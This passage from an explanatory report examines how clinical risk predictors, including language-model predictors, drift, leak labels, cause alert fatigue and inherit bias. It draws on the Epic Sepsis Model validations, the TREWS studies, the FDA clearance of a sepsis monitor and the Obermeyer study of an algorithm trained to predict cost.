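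Inserting AI-written summaries of earlier notes did more damage. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of the models' own summaries by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale at the highest dose. That drop was about half the normal variation between runs, but a measure of similarity to the doctors' own summaries fell for all seven models tested. Having an AI reword copied human notes without changing their content had no measurable effect, so the harm came from what the AI summaries contained or left out rather than from their style.

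In a second experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that the record did not support. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's illness and in 16% when it was not. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem. These tests measured summaries, not risk scores, but a predictor that read an unsupported "possible pulmonary embolism" could plausibly overestimate a patient's risk.

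AI-drafted notes also contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. One kind of error was recording a treatment as given after the doctor had explicitly withdrawn it. AI drafting may also change the vocabulary of notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examines how clinicians at a California health system replaced everyday words in AI drafts with clinical terms. If busier doctors sign drafts unedited, a predictor trained on older notes will have to process wording that was rare in its training data.

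CPLLM is also vulnerable to changes in wording, because its input includes the written descriptions of diagnosis codes. If the hospital's software supplier rewords a description, the input changes even though the patient and the code do not. The rewording would not affect a model that uses only code numbers.

Editing a prompt can change the output in the same way. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared three ways of asking for the same clinical decisions. Replacing a focused request with a broad one lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, by a median of about 10 points. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four general models to score 50 invented patients' risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They varied the prompt's style and added up to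 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour. Under every prompt, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point as irrelevant facts were added. The added facts mostly had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, but a prompt that called for formal logic shifted them substantially. The study measured instability and not accuracy, because invented patients have no outcomes to check the scores against.

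Software that feeds a model its own earlier assessment can also shift the model's predicted probabilities. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested this on 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. Including the earlier assessment moved later risk estimates by 15 percentage points on average, mostly upwards. ROC-AUC barely changed, from 0.545 to 0.541. The predictions were poor either way, with Brier scores of 0.281 and 0.284, which are worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% risk.

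Replacing the base model is the most drastic of these changes. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns that companies hosting language models update and withdraw versions on their own schedules, so a hospital's results can change even if its code and data do not. A hospital that runs a fine-tuned model on its own computers decides when to change the base model, but it cannot just swap in a new one. CPLLM's fine-tuning, for example, consists of small corrections to one base model's weights, which would be meaningless if applied to another's.

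Much of this evidence comes from general models without fine-tuning, so the size of the effect on a fine-tuned predictor is uncertain. A hospital can measure the effect of a new template, description, prompt or base model by scoring the same past patients with the old and new versions. It can see whether the scores changed without knowing the patients' outcomes, but it needs the outcomes to judge which version is better.

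### When staff act on the predictions

When a hospital acts on a predictor's warnings, it changes the data later used to judge the predictor. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example discharges 1,000 patients a month and flags 300, of whom 90 would return without help. It phones all 300, and the calls prevent 40% of those readmissions. Only 54 patients return, or 18% of the flagged group, although the predictor gave them a 30% risk. ROC-AUC also falls from 0.72 to 0.65, so the predictor appears to have become worse even though it helped keep 36 people out of hospital.

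If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model predicts an 18% risk for the same group. That is below the 20% threshold, so the nurses stop calling and the number of patients who return goes back up to 90.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this feedback with data on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, changed some patients' recorded outcomes as if staff had saved them, retrained the model, and repeated the process. The preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag.

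One round of retraining on the Boston data cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and ROC-AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, even assuming staff saved only 5% of correctly flagged patients. The model then flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the readmission example.

Another assumption probably explains much of this loss. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would neglect some patients predicted to survive, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whose survival was correctly predicted. When the threshold must catch 90% of deaths, a few deaths among low-risk patients can lower it considerably. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model was not used, 0.48 when staff saved 5% of the flagged patients and 0.41 when they saved 50%. The first drop was 0.12, but saving ten times as many patients lowered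 specificity by only another 0.07, which suggests that neglect accounts for a good part of the loss.

The simulation also showed that using one model can make the data less reliable for another. Preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths, so a model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was developed after a kidney-injury model came into use. When two models were in use together, acting on one model's predictions made some of the other's out of date. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after each change in a patient's care.

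Simulations tested two remedies for the feedback from retraining: removing patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and adding an input that marked those patients. These mostly restored PR-AUC but not specificity, and no updating method tested worked in every case. Leaving the model unchanged is not a solution either, because calibration drifted in the VA study. The simulated models used tabular data, but the feedback problem lies in the recorded outcomes, so it would affect a language model too.

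Treatment may already have affected the training data before anyone installs the predictor. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out that most predictors are built from records in which some patients had received the treatment that the predictor is meant to guide. A patient may look low-risk in these records only because someone arranged good follow-up.

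### Harm that improves the score

Feedback can also make a harmful predictor look good. van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, of a cancer centre that wants to use less radiotherapy in patients near the end of life. The centre treats only patients who are predicted to live at least six months. The prediction model relies on how fast the tumour grows, because patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

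| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months if all are treated | Alive at six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The policy causes 20 more deaths, and ROC-AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. By contrast, if a readmission programme gives new help to high-risk patients and the help works, ROC-AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the predictor because of that fall would be ending a successful programme.

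Calibration is also an unreliable sign of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, using it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients to whom the change made no difference. In the cancer example, survival for patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20% after release. A model that had correctly predicted 40% would now be too optimistic, which would at least alert the centre, but one that had wrongly predicted 20% would now appear perfectly calibrated.

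The proofs assume that patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Real programmes are more complicated, so a change in ROC-AUC alone cannot show whether patients benefited. The result still undermines any monitoring plan that treats stable accuracy as proof of safety.

### What to log and when the outcomes arrive

For every prediction, the hospital should store the time, the predicted risk, the threshold and the exact text the model received. It should also store the versions of the model, the prompt and the code descriptions, so that it can trace a change in scores to its source. Vaid and colleagues add that hospitals should record whether and when staff acted on each prediction. Without that record, nobody can later tell which patients' care changed.

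A patient discharged on 31 March counts as readmitted if they return by 30 April, so the hospital cannot finish counting readmissions among patients discharged in March until May. Returns to other hospitals may take longer to appear in its data, or may never appear.

Hospitals can check the average predicted risk, the share of patients flagged, the length of notes and the number of missing inputs every day, without waiting for patients' outcomes. A jump in any of these on the day of a software update points to a fault in the data. But these checks will miss the effect of a new treatment that lowers patients' risk without changing what doctors write.

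### How many patients it takes to detect drift

Once outcomes are in, the basic check compares the observed rate with the average predicted risk. Suppose the predictor expects 15% of patients to return and the true rate has risen to 18%. The number of patients needed to detect the rise is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.15 and p₁ is 0.18. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is

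n = (1.96 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.384)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,160

At the higher rate, about 210 of these patients would return. This fits the rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 events. Comparing two periods with each other, instead of comparing one period with a fixed prediction, takes about 2,400 patients in each period.

A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month would collect 1,160 patients in about five weeks and know their outcomes a month later. Collecting that many from a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would take about a year. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Limiting that chance to about 5% would raise the number of patients needed per test to about 2,000.

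Besides detecting changes in the overall rate, the hospital should draw a calibration plot and check ROC-AUC and net benefit, both overall and in the groups it most wants to help.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or switch off

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores jump on the day of an update | Restore the old version and test the new one on past patients |
| Ranking is steady, but risks are too high or too low by a similar factor | Recalibrate on recent patients |
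| Ranking has worsened, overall or in an important group | Retrain, then repeat the silent test |
| PPV is below the threshold | Switch off and return to the previous way of choosing patients |

The last rule follows from the formula for net benefit, which is positive only when PPV is higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, flagging patients does more harm than good once fewer than one in five of them would return to hospital without help. A successful programme also lowers the observed PPV by preventing returns, so the last three responses are safe only if the evidence comes from patients whose care did not depend on the score.

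Davis and colleagues advise updating when performance changes quickly, not just on a fixed yearly or twice-yearly schedule. Waiting for enough outcomes can be the wrong choice in an emergency. Vaid and colleagues cite a sepsis model that a hospital took out of use when the COVID-19 pandemic changed its patient population. Before release, a hospital should decide who can take a model out of use and whether a regulator must approve an update.

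### Keeping an untreated comparison

A hospital can learn most directly what would have happened without the predictor by not acting on its predictions for some randomly chosen patients. This is easier to justify when staff cannot help everyone. If nurses can phone only 270 of the 300 patients flagged each month, the hospital can randomly choose the 30 who get no call and hide their scores from ward staff.

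In the example, 30% of patients without a call would return, compared with 18% of those who received one. About 100 patients without a call and 900 with one would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the hospital would reach those numbers in less than four months. If the calls clearly helped, the hospital would have more reason to hire another nurse and less reason to continue the lottery.

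Doctors who see scores for some patients may change how they treat similar patients without scores, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get access to the predictor. They consider comparisons of outcomes before and after release much weaker, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

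The hospital can also update the model using data from the 30 flagged patients it randomly chose not to phone, since calls did not affect their outcomes. It can combine them with the unflagged patients, whose care the predictor did not change, and count each of the 30 ten times to represent all 300 flagged patients. A model recalibrated on this group estimates each patient's risk if nobody phones them, which nurses need to know when deciding whom to phone.

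## The Epic Sepsis Model: external validation and alert fatigue

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. A revised version ranks patients by risk more accurately, but most of its alerts are still false. Neither version is a language model, but a language model could have the same problems, which came largely from how developers defined sepsis, when they counted a prediction as correct, and how many alerts staff had to handle.

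### What Epic reported

The original model is a logistic regression that uses data in the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* states that Epic gave the model's ROC-AUC as 0.76 to 0.83, and that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software.

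### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by Michigan researchers, examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and found a ROC-AUC of 0.63 for the model. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
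|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, so patients with an alert were just under twice as likely to have it as patients overall.

A PPV of 12% means about seven false alarms for each case found. That rate could be acceptable, because checking a patient takes minutes and untreated sepsis can kill. But most of the 843 patients correctly flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert was most likely to help the 183 who did not. If only they could benefit, staff would have to check 37 other patients for each one helped.

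These figures count each stay once. If staff rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before release. In the statement quoted by Jercich, the company said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It recommended a higher threshold for ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

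The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6 and left the ROC-AUC of 0.63 unchanged. The argument that the model should have been tuned is stronger if tuning includes adjusting its weights to local patients, which can improve how it ranks patients by risk.

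A study at five other hospitals tested higher thresholds. EHRIntelligence reports that at scores of 8 to 10, the model had better specificity than three older sepsis scores, but it missed more cases and gave later warnings than two of them. Epic responded that its model was the most accurate of those tested and that each hospital chooses its own threshold, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

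Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A hospital can benefit from a mediocre predictor if alerts lead staff to treat sepsis faster, but the association alone does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

No single test diagnoses sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition. Epic's developers used billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which include signs of organ damage. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong.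 But he objected that a model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing matters. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

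| Scores counted | ROC-AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A model can get a ROC-AUC of 0.87 here by giving high scores to patients whom doctors are already treating. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the model through its inputs. The original Epic model uses antibiotics as an input. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Before that first order, the model's PPV was about the same as the base rate, so an alert did not help staff identify which patients had sepsis.

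Leakage explains only part of the drop. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less data. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off to the first sign of treatment. The ROC-AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, which suggests that its dependence on orders caused the additional drop.

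Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Both findings could be true if the alerts helped by speeding up care for patients already suspected of having sepsis.

### Differences between hospitals

A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals examined why the model's performance varied. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the model works worst in the hospitals that need it most.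 NYUTron showed a similar weakness in older and sicker patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The updated version did better at all four, with ROC-AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The original's best result was slightly above Epic's own range, so it did not perform as poorly everywhere as it did at Michigan, where its ROC-AUC was 0.63. When the researchers counted only scores from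 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the updated version's ROC-AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

The table shows the new version's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system. In the last column, every score above the threshold counts as an alert.

| Health system | Base rate | ROC-AUC | Threshold | PPV per stay | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
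| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the best ROC-AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The thresholds differ widely even though every system had fine-tuned the model locally. Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold.

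Two features of the study may make the model look more accurate than it is. The model produces no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Staff also received the alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's release, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

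A silent test avoids the second problem. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new version, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first evaluated each stay by its highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave a ROC-AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one.

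They then checked, for each hour's score, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average ROC-AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly method is closer to what staff experience, because they do not know in advance which eight hours will matter. It also prevents the model from scoring better simply because sepsis is most common soon after arrival. This timing effect and local fine-tuning may both help explain why Wong and colleagues, who pooled scores from all hours, found higher values of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window.

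### The alert load on one ward

How much work alerts create depends on the number of patients, the share above the alert threshold, how often the software repeats an alert and how long each check takes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured that share for the original model at a threshold of 6, counting at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 23% within about a month of those cases. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

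The next table applies these shares to a hypothetical ward with 30 patients, where each check takes 15 minutes. The last row uses the new version at Michigan's threshold. That version scores each patient 96 times a day, or 2,880 times for the ward. About 4% of scores were above the threshold in patients who did not develop sepsis within 12 hours.

| Situation | Alerts per day | Staff time per day |
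|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the pandemic | 2.7 | 41 minutes |
| Original model, early pandemic | 6.9 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| New version, an alert for every high score | about 115 | about 29 hours |

The last arrangement would be unworkable on any ward, so hospitals mute repeat alerts. Muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one limits that patient to three alerts a day. But an early false alarm can then suppress a correct alert a few hours later. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the hourly ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

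A lower base rate does little to reduce the number of alerts, because most alerts are false. If sepsis had been half as common in the 2021 Michigan study, and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the share of stays with an alert would have fallen only from 18.1% to 17.6%. PPV would have dropped from 12% to about 6%.

Suppose nurses on the invented ward have an hour a day for checks, enough for four alerts. That would cover a typical day before the pandemic, but at 6.9 alerts a day, about 40% would go unchecked. If nurses check alerts in the order they arrive, they will miss true alerts as often as false ones, and with a model whose sensitivity is 33%, they will reach only about 19% of sepsis patients through its alerts. It would be better to raise the threshold until the model produces four alerts a day, so that the patients skipped are those with the lowest scores.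 Michigan paused the alerts entirely in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

### How false alarms lead staff to ignore true ones

Alert fatigue can reduce the benefit further, even when staff have time for every alert. If seven of every eight alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses one unread is usually right and gets back to work sooner. After weeks of false alerts, the nurse may start dismissing the true ones too. Fewer patients then get help, although the software's measured sensitivity stays the same. Neither tests on old records nor silent tests can detect this, because staff don't see the alerts in either.

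Some of the most detailed figures on dismissal come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis predictor developed at Johns Hopkins University. It prompts staff to record whether they think a flagged patient has sepsis. Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals and flagged 6.7% of them. Staff recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged patients, and on 73% within three hours. They were less likely to respond promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

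Staff did not confirm 29% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated for patients later classed as having sepsis. Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and when patients lacked typical symptoms. Some of these patients may not yet have had sepsis when staff assessed them, so some dismissals may have been correct. TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis patients, but staff confirmed the alert for only 55%.

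### TREWS and the clearance of Bayesian Health's monitor

TREWS appears to have been more accurate than Epic's original model. About 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, although sepsis occurred in only 2.1% of encounters. The studies used different definitions of sepsis and rules about timing, which may explain part of the difference.

Suchi Saria, one of the developers of TREWS, founded Bayesian Health, which sells a sepsis monitor. The company's announcement of 12 May 2026, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes), cites a 2022 study of TREWS in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on alerts in time. The comparison was not randomised. In the two years of TREWS data, staff were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with high overall severity of illness, who are more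 likely to die regardless of the alert. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias but may not remove it. A real benefit is still plausible, because patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered almost two hours sooner than others.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the monitor on 30 April, before the company's announcement. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the review took almost 14 months. Until then, most continuous sepsis monitors had operated without FDA clearance.

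The clearance summary from the FDA (2026) describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Doctors reviewed every case that software had not ruled out as clearly free of sepsis, which is a stronger standard than billing codes. The monitor flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and left 89.5% of the other encounters unflagged. The study plan required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both figures. Sensitivity missed that target, with a lower end of 74.2%, but the FDA cleared the monitor based on its overall performance. Of 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct, so there were about 7.6 false flags for each true one.

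The company's announcement instead gives a sensitivity of 82% and says that physicians confirmed one in three cases, figures that come from the TREWS study. A physician's judgement after seeing an alert is also a less independent check than a later review of the record.

The announcement describes the monitor as the first cleared product to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it, but the figures in the clearance summary do not show that its flags come this early. A flag could count as correct even if it appeared as much as 24 hours after sepsis began. The monitor's inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, any of which could reflect a doctor's suspicion. Repeating Kamran and colleagues' analysis on this device would show how often it warns staff before they begin to act.

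### Interrupting alerts and ranked lists

A readmission predictor can work without interrupting anyone, by giving each patient one score near discharge and putting the highest-risk patients on a list for a nurse. The hospital in the earlier example discharges about 33 patients a day and can phone ten of them. It can choose the ten with the highest scores each day, so its workload does not depend on a threshold.

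A false positive on a list also does less harm than a false sepsis alert. It leads to a phone call that takes a few minutes of planned time, whereas the alert may interrupt a nurse who is giving another patient medicine. Nurses may still become fatigued and begin to rush the calls if they find nothing to do for most patients on the list.

A list of fixed length can hide a rise in risk. If a bad winter makes every patient sicker, an alert system produces more alerts and staff complain, as they did at Michigan, but a list of ten names stays at ten. A patient with a 25% risk who would have received a call in summer may not get one in winter, and the hospital won't notice unless it tracks the predicted risk of the last patient on the list.

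Lists can also help with sepsis, but only when the response can wait. Wong and colleagues suggest using the new Epic model to put patients on a watchlist. Staff would handle four to eight alerts per sepsis case when counting sepsis at any later point in the stay, compared with 21 to 35 when counting only sepsis within 12 hours. A watchlist could prompt closer monitoring, but a patient whose blood pressure is falling needs immediate care.

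### Clinicians' suspicions in the notes

Label leakage could be worse in a language model, because notes record what clinicians think. A doctor who writes that a patient is starting antibiotics for possible sepsis already suspects it. A model trained on such notes could reach a high ROC-AUC by finding these sentences, without identifying any cases that clinicians had not already suspected. Developers can test for this by removing all text written after the first treatment order and measuring performance again.

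Readmission predictors can have the same problem. NYUTron's much higher scores for planned readmissions may have come from discharge notes that mentioned the next admission. A hospital should check how well a model ranks patients when planned readmissions are excluded. It could also look separately at patients for whom staff had already arranged extra follow-up, since a high score adds little for them.

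A hospital that buys a language-model predictor should ask the vendor how it defined the outcome and which text was available to the model at the time of each prediction. The hospital still needs to run a silent test on its own patients, because Epic's revised model did not perform equally well everywhere, even with local fine-tuning. If the software rescores patients whenever someone adds a note, the test should count every alert, as Tuttle and colleagues did. A readmission score issued once at discharge can't produce repeated alerts for the same stay.

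Language models might also reduce false alarms. In one experimental system, when a conventional sepsis score is uncertain, a language model reads the patient's notes and looks for other illnesses that could explain the patient's condition. Developers would need to test this filter for leakage too, because a note that attributes a fever to something else may mean that a doctor has already ruled out sepsis.

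## A care-management algorithm trained on cost: gaps between patient groups

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who received the same risk score from one widely used algorithm. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. It was not a language model, but a language model trained to predict costs would probably have the same fault. Readmissions and diagnosis codes, the usual labels for language-model predictors, can also misrepresent how ill patients are.

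### The same score for sicker patients

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

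Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later diagnoses, test results and costs. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The number of diagnoses depends partly on how often patients see a doctor, so the researchers also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. These were also worse among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores.

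To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but a hospital could not achieve the same increase just by changing the label.

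### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Cost was a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the outcome of interest, here illness. The algorithm would have passed the usual accuracy check, which compares predictions with the label. Among patients with the median score, average costs the next year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

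Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed this gap, and leaving race out of the inputs did not remove it.

All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

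### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. Each model ranked patients held out from training, and the table shows the highest-ranked 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
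| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked as highest risk. The new group accounted for less of the total cost than the original group but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which the programme had a better chance of reducing.

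The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

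Cost made some sense as a label because the programme was partly meant to save money. Other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, also predicted cost. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost or illness would be a better label. Even these labels rest on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help.

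### Readmission and diagnosis codes as labels

A readmission label records that a patient came back to a hospital covered by the data. It misses patients who needed to return but could not or did not, and those who went elsewhere. Suppose two groups of patients both have a true readmission risk of 25%. In one group, 10% of returns are to hospitals outside the data, and in the other, 30% are. A model that learns the recorded rates perfectly will predict 22.5% for the first group and 17.5% for the second. If patients with a predicted risk above 20% get follow-up calls, only the first group will get them. A calibration check against the same records would not detect the underestimates.

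Diagnosis codes have a similar weakness, because a patient usually gets one only after seeing a doctor and having a test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that a negative label may mean only that nobody tested the patient. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing in Black and white emergency patients at two teaching hospitals. It matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, so that these factors would not explain a difference in testing.

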